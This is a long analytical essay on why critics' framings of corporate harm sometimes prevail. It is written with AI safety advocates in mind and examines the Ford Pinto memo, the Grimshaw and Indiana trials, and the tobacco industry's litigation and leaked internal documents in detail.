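# What lets advocates' counterframes prevail over industry accounts of harm

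## What do companies and their critics contest after a harm?

When a product hurts people, the company that made it and the people who hold it responsible usually give different accounts of the same events. Scholars of politics and communication call such an account a frame. Which frame prevails affects whom the public blames, what juries decide and whether the product changes. Companies start with most of the advantages because they have the data, the engineers, the lawyers and the advertising budget. Yet in three well-known American disputes, over the Ford Pinto, cigarettes and Facebook, the critics' frame largely prevailed. Those disputes are relevant to AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign for limits on advanced AI mainly because of severe or catastrophic risks, and who face companies with the same advantages.

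Suppose a man of fifty-five dies of liver disease after thirty years of heavy drinking. Two accounts of his death can agree on the medical facts but differ on what to blame and what to do. In one, most people drink without trouble and he was among the few who do not, either because he didn't know the risks or because he knew them and carried on. The remedy is to inform people like him better and make more low-alcohol beer available. It is just as easy to blame cheap spirits, advertising that reached him at fourteen, and governments that let both continue, in which case the price should go up and marketing should be restricted.

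*A Framing Analysis of Consultation Submissions on the WHO Global Strategy* examined comments that governments, companies and charities sent to the World Health Organization about its alcohol strategy. It sorted the causes of harm they named into individual choice, social norms and under-regulation. Private-sector bodies were the most likely to name individual choice, though an Estonian and a Latvian ministry also did. Nobody who appealed to "responsible" drinking defined the term.

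### What a frame does

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing, in terms much later research uses, as picking out some aspects of something and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of it. That view can include what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those who caused it, and what to do about it, though a single text need not contain all four. The first story about the drinker has a problem (irresponsible drinking), a cause (ignorance or weakness), a moral judgement (he bears most of the responsibility) and a remedy (information).

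A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it. Only the wording differed, so the experiment has limited bearing on disputes over products, where critics usually bring new facts as well as new wording. It doesn't show how much each contributes.

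New facts alone may not be enough. Entman distinguished between reporting scattered facts that contradict a dominant frame and challenging the frame itself. A reporter can follow every rule of objectivity and quote a doctor on the price of vodka in the tenth paragraph of an article about irresponsible drinkers, but most readers will still come away thinking about irresponsible drinkers. To change their minds, critics need a rival account with its own cause, culprit and remedy.

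The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman call a rival frame a counterframe when it comes after another frame, argues for an opposing position, and the earlier frame has already affected opinion. The tobacco case meets the third condition, because cigarette makers spent decades persuading smokers that the scientific case against smoking was still open, and their critics had to change that belief. Most people who read about burning Pintos in 1977 had probably never heard Ford's side, so the critics' job was easier. In the Pinto case, the word "counterframe" fits only in a looser sense, as the critics' answer to an industry account, which is the explanation that a company or its trade offers in its own defence.

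### The usual industry accounts

Companies rely on a few defences, often several at once. One is that nobody has proved the harm. This is most plausible for what Calhoun and Hiller, in *Coping with Insidious Injuries*, called insidious injuries. Their example was the harm from Johns-Manville's asbestos. Such an illness appears long after the exposure, and only in some of the people exposed. It may also have other causes, so that exposure only raises the odds. The injured live far apart and move in different circles, so it is hard for them to notice a pattern. A powerful company can use all of this to delay the consequences.

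A newer version of the same defence admits that something is wrong but calls the causes too complex for any simple measure. *‘Nothing can be done until everything is done’* found it across the food, soft-drink, alcohol and gambling industries, where companies used it to oppose sugar taxes, minimum prices for alcohol and tighter rules on gambling products. The causes are often complex, as they are for obesity, but that doesn't mean a measure aimed at one cause must wait for perfect evidence about the others.

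In another defence, the company admits the harm but blames it on the user's choice, as in the first story about the drinker. This works best where the danger is common knowledge. As early as 1898, a Tennessee court considered the harmfulness of cigarettes so widely known that nobody needed to prove it. This defence is hard to reconcile with disputing the science, because a company that does both has to claim that its customers knew what science had not established. Cigarette makers still disputed the science in public and argued in court that the danger was common knowledge.

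A company may also answer that its product met the standard in force. That moves the argument from whether people got hurt to whether the company did anything wrong, and it shifts some of the responsibility onto the regulator. American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not usually settle the matter, because a standard may be old or weak, or may not cover the point at issue.

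Once critics have internal documents, companies also commonly argue that the critics took them out of context. A company may say that the memo was about a different question, its author was junior, the study was small, or other records point the other way. Facebook responded to the Facebook Files largely in this way. Such replies are sometimes correct, but outsiders can rarely tell because the company holds the other records. It could release them, but they may also reflect badly on it.

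### From accident to intent

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what kind of cause was at work. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that a misfortune becomes a public problem only once people see it as something humans caused and could prevent, rather than as bad luck. She sorted the stories people tell about causes into four kinds, according to whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone meant the result.

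| Causal story | Purposeful action? | Intended result? | The heater fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | Lightning hit the power line and the heater caught fire. |
| Mechanical cause | No: a machine or a subordinate carries out someone else's design | Yes | The thermostat ran the heater at full power all night, as its designers had set it to do. |
| Inadvertence | Yes | No | Engineers chose a thinner cable to save money and did not foresee that it would overheat. |
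| Intent | Yes | Yes | Managers had tests showing that the cable overheated, and they sold the heater anyway. |

The entry for intent stretches the term, since the managers wanted to sell heaters, not to cause a fire. But people commonly treat knowing of a danger and carrying on as close enough to intending the harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter that summarises Stone's scheme, counts a cause as intentional when a person or group knowingly caused harm, and its examples include cigarette manufacturers who went on selling after they had evidence that cigarettes were harmful. Critics can therefore move a harm from inadvertence to intent with proof of knowledge, which is evidence that a company knew of a danger while it said otherwise or did nothing.

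Critics gain a lot by showing that managers knew of the danger. If the engineers made an honest mistake, the natural remedy is a better cable and perhaps some compensation, and the company can claim to be best placed to provide both. If the managers knew, people start to ask for punishment and outside supervision. It also becomes harder for the company to call the harm unproven, since its own staff had accepted it, or to say that customers chose a risk it had kept from them. In American courts, the company may also have to pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensation for the loss. These generally require something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as conscious disregard for other people's safety.

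Alleging intent is risky because intent is harder to prove than inadvertence. If critics base the allegation on one ambiguous memo, they give the company its best reply, which is that they took the memo out of context.

Blame does not always shift toward the powerful. *Measles, Media and Memory* applied Stone's categories to American newspaper coverage of measles after the vaccine arrived. Early reports treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later reports described inadvertence by individuals who did not understand the value of vaccination and politicians who cut budgets without realising that disease would spread. In the final phase, reporters turned to intent and accused individuals of deliberately spreading or believing misinformation. A company can try to shift blame in a similar way by arguing that reckless users knew what they were doing.

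### Four resources and four outcomes

To persuade people that a company knew about a harm, critics need evidence, and they need people to care about it. Four resources are the obvious candidates for meeting these needs. Internal documents are records that a company made for itself or a regulator, not for the public. Sympathetic victims are injured people who the public thinks did not deserve their injuries. The public usually sees a child this way more readily than a heavy drinker. Investigative journalists uncover what a company has not disclosed and explain it clearly to readers. Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who report wrongdoing to the authorities, the press or the public.

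In practice, these resources occur together, and one can lead to another. A whistleblower gives copied documents to a reporter. An injured family reads the article and finds a lawyer, who sues and obtains more documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over records and answer questions. The judge may issue a protective order that keeps this material from the public. When all four resources are present, it is hard to tell which of them was responsible for the outcome.

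"Winning" is about as hard to pin down. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- news coverage (did reporters adopt the critics' account, or did they report it as one side's allegation?)
- public blame (did people come to hold the company responsible, so far as surveys can tell?)
- findings in court (what did juries and judges decide about the company's conduct? A settlement is not a finding, since a company that settles usually admits nothing)
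- changes to rules or products (did new laws, recalls, redesigns or limits on marketing follow?)

Critics can succeed with the press, the public, a jury or legislators without succeeding with the others. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, so heavy coverage is poor evidence that the public blames the company. The public can be angry without proof that the product injured a particular plaintiff, but a jury needs that proof. A verdict binds only the parties to the case, and the company may find it cheaper to pay damages than to redesign the product. Legislators can pass a law without any verdict, or fail to pass one that most voters want.

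A causal story isn't always accompanied by the policy that seems to match it. Stone associated stories of inadvertence with liberals and stories of intent with conservatives. But *Measles, Media and Memory* found that as newspapers moved toward stories of intent, vaccination policy became more liberal, with a larger federal role and more local authority to require the vaccine.

### Three cases that critics won

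Ford sold the Pinto, a small, cheap car, through the 1970s, and critics charged that its fuel tank was prone to burst and burn in rear-end collisions. The Pinto memo, which the magazine Mother Jones made famous in 1977, is an internal Ford analysis from 1973 that weighed the cost of a safety change against a dollar value for deaths and injuries.

American cigarette makers disputed for decades that smoking caused disease. The tobacco documents are the millions of pages from their files that leaks and lawsuits made public, mostly in the 1990s.

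In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, a series of articles that drew on internal research and other records copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Much of the attention went to the company's own studies of how its photo-sharing app, Instagram, affected teenage girls. Families, school districts and states have since sued the company, now called Meta, over harm to young users.

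Critics won all three cases, which is why people still cite them and why they are limited as evidence. Each involves damaging internal documents. But if critics had equally damaging documents in a dozen failed campaigns that hardly anyone remembers, then having them may make little difference, and studying more successes would not reveal this. The same problem applies to victims, reporters and whistleblowers. The three cases can show what critics had tried before, what they then obtained, and which of the four outcomes changed afterwards and how soon. Testing whether documents help critics win requires a comparison, either through experiments in which people read competing frames or through cases that critics lost despite having the documents.

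## Did the Pinto memo show what critics said it showed?

The memo mostly did not show what critics claimed, which was that Ford had used it to decide to let Pinto owners burn. Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, three years after the car went on sale, to argue against a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. Other Ford records, now little remembered, come much closer to supporting the charge, and a California jury heard about them.

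### The tank behind the axle

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted it built quickly, to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. A new model normally took about 43 months from conception to production. The journalist Mark Dowie reported in *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) that Ford allowed just under 25 for the Pinto, so the company was making the factory tools while engineers were still testing the design.

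Makers of small cars in Europe and Japan preferred to put the fuel tank above the rear axle. According to the California Court of Appeals' *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the Pinto's styling required a tank behind the axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. A hard enough blow from the rear would push the tank forward into the differential housing (the casing around the gears in the middle of the axle), where exposed bolt heads could puncture the tank.

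The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that cars built in 1972 should withstand a 20-mile-per-hour impact with a fixed barrier without spilling much fuel. When Ford's engineers hit Pinto prototypes from behind with a moving barrier at 21 miles per hour, the tank punctured and leaked more than the proposed rule allowed. In a fixed-barrier test of a production Pinto at the same speed, a bolt head pierced the tank and the filler neck tore away.

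Modified cars did better in tests. A published case brief, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, lists a Pinto with a stiffened rear that passed at 20 miles per hour, tanks with rubber bladders that held at 21, and vehicles with the tank above the axle that passed at 31. Most of the remedies cost between $5 and $15 a car.

Ford defended the Pinto with several of the usual industry accounts. Other American makers also put the fuel tank behind the axle in their small cars. No federal standard covered rear impacts until the 1977 model year, so the Pinto broke no rule. Dowie reported that while NHTSA was considering such a standard, Ford's lobbyists argued in turn that vehicle fires were a minor problem, that rear-end collisions were rare, and that most people who died in burning cars would have died of the impact anyway. NHTSA studied each argument, which took years.

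The regulator added to the confusion during the eight-year delay that Dowie blamed entirely on Ford. It first proposed a test with a 20-mile-per-hour blow from a moving barrier, which Ford publicly supported. In August 1970, the month Pinto production began, the regulator switched to a fixed barrier, which carmakers considered much harsher. Ford then decided to meet the milder standard voluntarily in all its cars by 1973. This counts only slightly in Ford's favour, because the prototypes had failed a nearly identical test.

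### From the lawyers' files to a magazine

Lawyers for burned motorists were among the first outsiders to see a pattern. In April 1974, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, used the lawyers' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries to petition NHTSA for a recall. The agency found too little evidence to open an investigation, and the petition stalled until 1977, according to the center's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*. A December 1976 Washington Post article headlined "Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank" did not lead to an investigation either.

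The lawyers for Richard Grimshaw, a teenager who had suffered severe burns in a Pinto, gave Dowie a copy of the memo before their case came to trial, and he also drew on the Center's files. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer and executive who had run the crash-testing programme, told the law professor Gary Schwartz in an interview that he was another of Dowie's sources, as the philosopher John Danley notes in *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005).

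Dowie's article began with a Ford president who had escaped from his own burning Lincoln in the 1960s. It then described a woman who burned to death in a stalled Pinto and a 13-year-old boy who survived with terrible injuries. Dowie changed their names and set the crash in Minneapolis, but it closely resembles the one in Grimshaw's lawsuit. He charged that Ford knew from its tests that the tank ruptured easily, that it owned the patent on a safer one, and that it had waited eight years because, according to a cost-benefit analysis, it "wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

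On August 10, 1977, Dowie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a news conference in Washington, and the Center refiled its petition. The magazine had also printed a coupon for readers to mail to NHTSA. Within a week the agency opened an investigation. It had turned the Center down three years earlier, when the Center had victims but no magazine article or Ford papers. But by 1977 more people had sued, and NHTSA was entering what two historians of the agency, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, called a heyday for recalls, so the article may not fully explain why the agency acted.

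### A verdict, a recall and an acquittal

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving Grimshaw, then 13, from Anaheim to Barstow, California, when her six-month-old Pinto stalled in the middle lane of the freeway. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, and flames filled the car. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw lost parts of several fingers and of his left ear. Nine years after the crash, the appeal court wrote that he still faced a decade of operations.

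In February 1978, after a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the jurors chose the second figure to exceed Ford's $124 million profit on the Pinto. The trial judge gave Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial. The reduced award was less than half a percent of Ford's after-tax income for 1976, though the judge later said it was still about five times larger than any other punitive award in the state.

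That May, NHTSA told Ford that it considered the fuel system defective. On June 9, Ford agreed to recall about 1.5 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats to fit a plastic shield around the tank and a longer filler neck. Ford denied that the cars had a defect and said it wanted to end public concern. Two days later, CBS's 60 Minutes broadcast a segment called "Is Your Car Safe?"

NHTSA had made its test of the Pinto unusually severe. According to *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (1999), by the sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann, the agency's engineers used a large car instead of the standard barrier, weighted the car's nose so it would slide under the Pinto, switched on its headlights and filled the Pinto's tank with petrol. Most small cars of the time would have failed too. When asked about this, an agency engineer replied that a shoplifter can't excuse himself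 by pointing to friends who got away with it.

Repair parts were due at dealers by mid-September. On August 10, a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana, and three teenage girls burned to death. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, which carried a maximum fine of $30,000. The law professor Richard Epstein recounted in *Is Pinto Criminal?* (1980) that hostility toward Ford was so strong that the court moved the trial about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac.

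Jurors had to decide only whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or offer repairs before the day of the crash. Ford spent about $1 million on its defence, while the local prosecutor had about $20,000. The jury watched films in which other cars suffered similar damage when a van struck them, but the judge excluded NHTSA's crash tests. The jury acquitted Ford on March 13, 1980. The verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the tank's design, since jurors could have thought the design was bad and still acquitted.

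### The sum

Ford's analysts wanted to know whether a proposed rule was worth its cost to society. They estimated that the necessary change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires a year. They valued a death at $200,000, an injury at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, according to the table that the magazine reprinted as Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*. The benefit was therefore:

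(180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $36.0 million + $12.1 million + $1.5 million ≈ $49.5 million

The memo's estimated cost for the change was $11 a vehicle for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. That comes to $137.5 million, which the memo lists as $137 million, nearly three times the estimated benefit.

Whether the rule's benefits exceed its $137.5 million cost depends heavily on the value placed on preventing a death. Preventing injuries and vehicle losses accounts for $13.5 million of the benefits. If everything else stays the same, preventing 180 deaths would have to be worth the remaining $124 million, or about $690,000 per death, for the rule to break even.

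Dowie disputed two of the other figures. Ford had assumed one burn injury for every death in a car fire, but the head of a burn centre told him the ratio was about ten to one. Dowie had also obtained a confidential Ford analysis in which a rubber bladder cost only $5.08 a car. He did not redo the calculation with either number, and the two affect the result differently.

| Change to Ford's figures | Benefit | Cost | Does the rule pay? |
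|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49.5 million | $137.5 million | No |
| $278,000 for a death (the regulator's figure after inflation) | $63.6 million | $137.5 million | No |
| $5.08 a vehicle instead of $11 | $49.5 million | $63.5 million | No |
| Ten injuries for every death | $158.1 million | $137.5 million | Yes |
| $690,000 for a death | $137.7 million | $137.5 million | Yes, barely |

Assuming ten injuries for every death would have reversed Ford's conclusion, though the lower price of the bladder alone would not have. But Ford counted only serious burns, and the ten-to-one ratio probably includes milder ones, for which $67,000 each would be too high. Ford had tested the bladder in rear-end crashes, and it is unclear how well it would have worked in the accidents the memo covered.

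### A paper about rollovers

Those accidents were rollovers. The table's heading, which the magazine printed in full, refers to the "Static Rollover Test", in which testers turn a vehicle over and measure how much fuel leaks out. Grush and Saunby, of Ford's safety engineering division, wrote the memo for the company to submit to NHTSA in its case against the proposed rule.

The number of vehicles also shows that the memo's calculation was for the whole industry, not just the Pinto. It covers 12.5 million vehicles, roughly a year's sales by every manufacturer in the United States, while Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year at the car's peak. The 180 deaths were the analysts' estimate for all 12.5 million vehicles. The memo contains no estimate of how many people would die in Pintos struck from behind.

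Ford took its value for a life from NHTSA, which had published a figure of $200,725 in 1972, and rounded it down. Dowie reported that the industry had pressed the agency to produce such a figure, so Ford was not an innocent user of it. But the figure estimated the loss to society from a death, not what Ford expected to pay the victim's family.

Dowie disclosed some of this. He wrote that Ford had sent the memo to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, and he mentioned rollovers, though he claimed that the $11 change would also have protected tanks in rear-end collisions. A careful reader could have worked out that the memo was a lobbying paper, but few would have, because Dowie had already named Ford's cost-benefit analysis as the reason for the delay in fixing the Pinto.

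Later versions of the story dropped even those qualifications. The Center for Auto Safety still describes a study suggesting that Ford would spend less on compensating burn victims and their families than on modifying the tank. A handout from the Australian business school AGSM sets out the calculation and adds, "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto." The memo's comparison included neither of those costs, and Ford had settled the car's design by 1970.

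It is still fair to criticise Ford for the memo. The company told the government that preventing 180 deaths a year was not worth $11 a vehicle, and it used a doubtful count of injuries to reach that conclusion. People who oppose putting any price on lives will also object to the memo. But these are criticisms of how Ford lobbied, and NHTSA itself accepted the method of pricing lives.

### What the jury had instead

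Ford built Gray's Pinto in October 1971, and she crashed the following May, so a memo from 1973 could not have influenced the car's design or the decision to sell it. The Grimshaw jury probably never saw the memo. On appeal, Ford objected to a different cost document that was far less damaging, and it would hardly have left out the memo if the trial judge had admitted that too.

The jury did have a report by Ford engineers, "Fuel System Integrity Program Financial Review". It came up in April 1971 at one of the product review meetings that Ford vice presidents chaired and attended. The engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to fit bladders or padded "flak suits" around fuel tanks. These would cost $4 to $8 a car, and waiting would save $20.9 million.

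This is far better proof that Ford knew of the danger than the famous memo. It dealt with Ford's own cars, including the Pinto, and it reached managers six months before the factory built Gray's Pinto. Copp also testified that Ford's top management had gone ahead with the car knowing that the tank was vulnerable and cheap to fix.

The appeal court upheld the $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford. It held that the jury could reasonably infer that managers had delayed a cheap fix to save money. It also found "ample evidence" of malice, which under California law included conscious disregard of probable injury to others. The court said Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". That phrase fits the 1973 memo better than the 1971 report, which, by the court's account, put no price on a life.

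The California Court of Appeals explained in its opinion that it had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that had won at trial. Schwartz noted that the opinion never mentions Ford's main argument, that the Galaxie had hit Gray's car at more than 50 miles per hour. Grimshaw's lawyers accepted that no fuel system of the time would have survived a crash at that speed, but they put the speed much lower, and both sides had plenty of evidence. The opinion therefore establishes that a reasonable jury could believe Grimshaw's side, but not that his side was right on every point.

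### Five hundred deaths or twenty-seven?

Dowie wrote that, by conservative estimates, Pinto crashes had killed 500 people who would not have been seriously hurt without the fire, and that the number might be as high as 900. He did not explain the basis for either figure. NHTSA's investigators counted 27 deaths from 1970 to mid-1977 in rear-end crashes that led to fires.

The tank may have killed fewer than 27 people, because NHTSA did not try to separate those who burned to death from those the impact would have killed anyway. The true number could also be somewhat higher, because investigators may have missed deaths before 1975, when the national database of fatal accidents began, but it's very hard to see how they could have missed more than 470.

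Lee and Ermann pointed out that investigators attributed another 27 deaths to a fault in the Pinto's transmission. Few people now associate the car with that fault. If the number of deaths determined which dangers become scandals, both faults should have been about equally likely to become one.

### What the revisionists left standing

Schwartz began the reassessment with *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), which compared the Pinto with its rivals and found its safety record fairly ordinary. By his figures, as cited in *Polishing up the Pinto*, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars on the road, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. Its overall death rate was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below in 1976. Danley wondered why nobody had written a "VW Madness" about the Volkswagen Beetle, which did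 much worse.

The Pinto looks worse when the comparison covers only rear-end crashes with fire. In a Ford analysis of the years 1975 to 1980, its rate was 2.74, about a fifth higher than the 2.24 for other compacts. The comparison is rough because the other compacts' rate was lowered by the Beetle, which had its engine in the back and its fuel tank elsewhere, and the Pinto's by the improved models sold from 1977.

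These findings don't conflict with the crash tests. Fires after rear-end collisions cause a very small share of road deaths, so a car with a weak tank can be about as safe overall as its competitors, though a better tank would make it safer. Being typical isn't much of a defence either. Byron Bloch, a safety expert who testified for the prosecution in Indiana, conceded under cross-examination that the Pinto's flimsy bumper was about the same as those on three rival cars, and added, "I would say they were all bad." One of the three, the Chevrolet Vega, still passed rear-end tests that the Pinto failed.

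Lee and Ermann questioned whether anyone at Ford had made a cynical choice. In their account, engineers distrusted untried devices such as the bladder, considered the early crash tests inconclusive and put the tank where American carmakers usually put it. After reports of fires began to arrive in 1973, Ford's recall group reviewed them twice by its normal procedures and saw nothing to act on. In Stone's terms, Lee and Ermann shifted the explanation from intent back toward inadvertence.

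That argument is persuasive for 1970, when Ford was finishing the design, but less so after April 1971, when managers had a report giving the cost of protecting the tank and the savings from waiting. Schwartz, who did more than anyone to dispute critics' reading of the famous memo, reached a similar view from the trial record. A stronger bumper, a differential without bolts and a reinforced rear would together have cost $9 a car. He thought it plausible that Ford had rejected them mainly because of the cost, knowing that leaving them out would make deaths more likely.

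The memo did not show what critics said it showed, but other evidence supports much of what they concluded from it. Ford knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and had cheap ways to improve it, but put them off. The critics were wrong about the number of deaths and about how unusual the car was.

### How much did the critics win?

The critics won the news coverage outright, and Forbes still listed the Pinto among the worst cars of all time in 2004. It is harder to establish whether the public came to blame Ford. The transfer of the Indiana trial and the company's stated reason for the recall suggest that many people did, but neither measures public opinion directly. Production figures don't help, because output had already fallen from about 544,000 in 1974 to 224,000 in 1975, two years before Dowie's article, and it fell only 16 percent from 1977 to 1978.

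The critics won Grimshaw, the civil case about the Pinto's design, but lost the criminal case about the recall. Owners and their families filed about 117 lawsuits over rear-end crashes, and Ford preferred to settle after Grimshaw.

The campaign changed the product, but less than it may seem. NHTSA had adopted its rear-impact standard before the article appeared, and the 1977 Pinto came with a plastic shield in front of the tank. The campaign added the recall of older cars, which Dowie had doubted would happen because the new standard did not apply to cars already on the road.

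The memo helped the critics a great deal in the press but probably did nothing for them in the Grimshaw trial, where the crash tests and the 1971 report made a stronger case. That evidence takes several paragraphs to explain, while the memo fits in a small table with the price of a life on one side and $11 on the other. It seemed to show that Ford knew people would die and had calmly decided to save the money. Mock jurors in an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi also punished companies for weighing risks in this way.

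Ford correctly replied that critics had taken the memo out of context, but the context did not make the company look much better. To correct the record, Ford had to explain that it had put a dollar value on deaths in all carmakers' vehicles in order to fight a safety rule. Schwartz's full correction came fourteen years after the article, long after the verdict and the recall were settled.

Accuracy still matters for critics. Ford's own tests supported the broader accusation, and without them Grimshaw's lawyers would have had a much weaker case, however many people had read about the memo. The misreading also gave Ford's defenders an error that was easy to attack. Around 2010, after a WardsAuto columnist mentioned exploding Pintos, a Ford manager wrote to him that Schwartz had shown the whole thing to be a myth, although Schwartz had supported the jury's finding that Ford was liable. The columnist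 then told his readers that he had been "perpetuating an inaccuracy".

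## What did the tobacco documents change that medical evidence had not?

The documents weakened the cigarette companies' argument that smokers had chosen the risk. Medical evidence had, if anything, strengthened that argument, because the better known the danger was, the easier it became to blame people who went on smoking. The documents, which came out in the 1990s, showed that people inside the companies had regarded nicotine as addictive and smoking as a cause of cancer while the companies denied both. Judges, juries and state governments became much harder on the industry, but most of the public still blamed smokers.

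### What doctors had achieved by 1990

In January 1954, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1990, 94 percent did. Many people had also quit smoking. *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*, a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, put the share of adults who smoked at 42.4 percent in 1965 and 25.5 percent in 1990, after which the decline stalled.

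*The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) reported that tobacco companies had faced nearly 300 lawsuits since the 1950s without losing a verdict or paying a settlement. In product liability cases generally, plaintiffs won nearly half of those that went to trial. Of the nearly 150 tobacco suits that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or a ruling, and in most of the others the plaintiff gave up. The companies were partly responsible for this. *Epidemiology of the third wave of tobacco litigation in the United States* (Douglas, Davis and Beasley) quotes a memo in which a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds told colleagues that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money.

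Regulators had not done much either. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a warning that smoking might cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it the next year with a label saying only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". In the 1970s Congress also stopped the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating cigarettes.

### Doubt and choice

The tobacco industry first defended itself by arguing that the science was unsettled. In January 1954 the companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the link between smoking and cancer and promised to pay for research into it. In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, praised the strategy for "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

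The second defence was personal choice. The companies could argue that nobody had proved smoking caused a smoker's cancer, and that if it had, the smoker had known what people said about smoking and kept smoking. Richard Daynard, a law professor who helped plaintiffs' lawyers, called the combination a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense", but defendants can make fallback arguments. When Levin asked a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds's parent company whether he was conceding that smoking was dangerous, the lawyer said he was conceding that people were aware of "the claimed risks".

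More medical evidence did little for plaintiffs because a juror who found the companies' doubts about the harm of smoking ridiculous could still accept their argument that smokers knew the risk. Each new study made those doubts less believable, but it also made it harder to believe that a smoker hadn't known, a result that *Tobacco Litigation Trials* describes as a paradox. The warning label also helped the companies, which argued that Congress had decided what smokers needed to know and that nobody could sue over an inadequate warning. A federal appeals court agreed in 1986.

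To get past the choice defence, critics had to show that smokers were less free or less well informed than they seemed, and addiction was the obvious argument. Industry lawyers replied that 35 million Americans had quit, most without clinical help. But in private, according to a 1980 Tobacco Institute memo, they considered addiction "the most potent weapon" an opposing attorney could have in a lung cancer case, because the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

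### Three hundred documents and a split verdict

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, at 16, and died of lung cancer at 58. Her husband continued her lawsuit against Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard. Through discovery, her lawyers obtained thousands of internal documents, far more than any earlier plaintiff, and showed the jury about 300 of the most damaging. Some suggested that the industry had known of a suspected link with cancer for almost half a century. Judge H. Lee Sarokin ruled during the trial that jurors could find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue*.

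In June 1988 the jury awarded Rose Cipollone's husband $400,000 because Liggett's old advertisements had promised that its cigarettes were safe. It was the first time a jury had ordered a cigarette company to pay for a smoker's death. But the jurors rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, refused punitive damages, and held Cipollone 80 percent responsible because she had continued to smoke, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys Disagree on Who Really Won Smoking Case* reported. By the time of the verdict, the family's lawyers had put in about $2 million, and the other side an estimated $50 million or more. An appeals court later overturned the award, and the family's lawyers could not afford to continue.

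The Cipollone case suggests that damaging documents are not enough on their own. The companies' lawyers played down the documents and focused on Cipollone, whom they described as well informed and strong-willed. They pointed out that she had ignored her husband's pleas to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*. The law helped them, because her lawyers had to prove that a conspiracy had influenced her own decision to smoke, and documents about what the industry told the whole country were weak evidence of that.

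Few people outside the courtroom could read the documents. Cipollone and similar cases in the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages, according to Walburn's *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999). The companies said that many of the documents contained trade secrets, and judges kept those under protective orders.

### Four thousand pages that no judge had sealed

In February 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the ABC programme Day One said that cigarette makers were controlling the nicotine in their products to deliver doses of the drug. Two months later, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies swore before a congressional committee that nicotine was not addictive. Congress had few of the companies' files, so the hearing exposed no secrets. But it put a televised denial on the record, which critics could compare with the files if they ever got them.

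A paralegal named Merrell Williams already had some of those files. In 1988 a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco, had hired him to help identify the papers that could hurt the company most in court. He copied thousands of pages. After the firm laid him off in 1992, he learned that he had serious heart disease, which he blamed on the stress of reading the documents. He threatened to sue unless the firm settled with him, and the firm sued him for theft. On May 12, 1994, a box of his copies reached Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Cummings and Pollay report in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that the return address named the sender as "Mr Butts".

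The leaked papers came to about 4,000 pages, a tiny fraction of what lawyers had extracted in the 1980s. They mattered more than the earlier documents because Brown & Williamson had lost control of them. The company sued to have them removed from UCSF's library, but the California courts let the university make them public through its *Litigation Documents* collection. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that it was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug".

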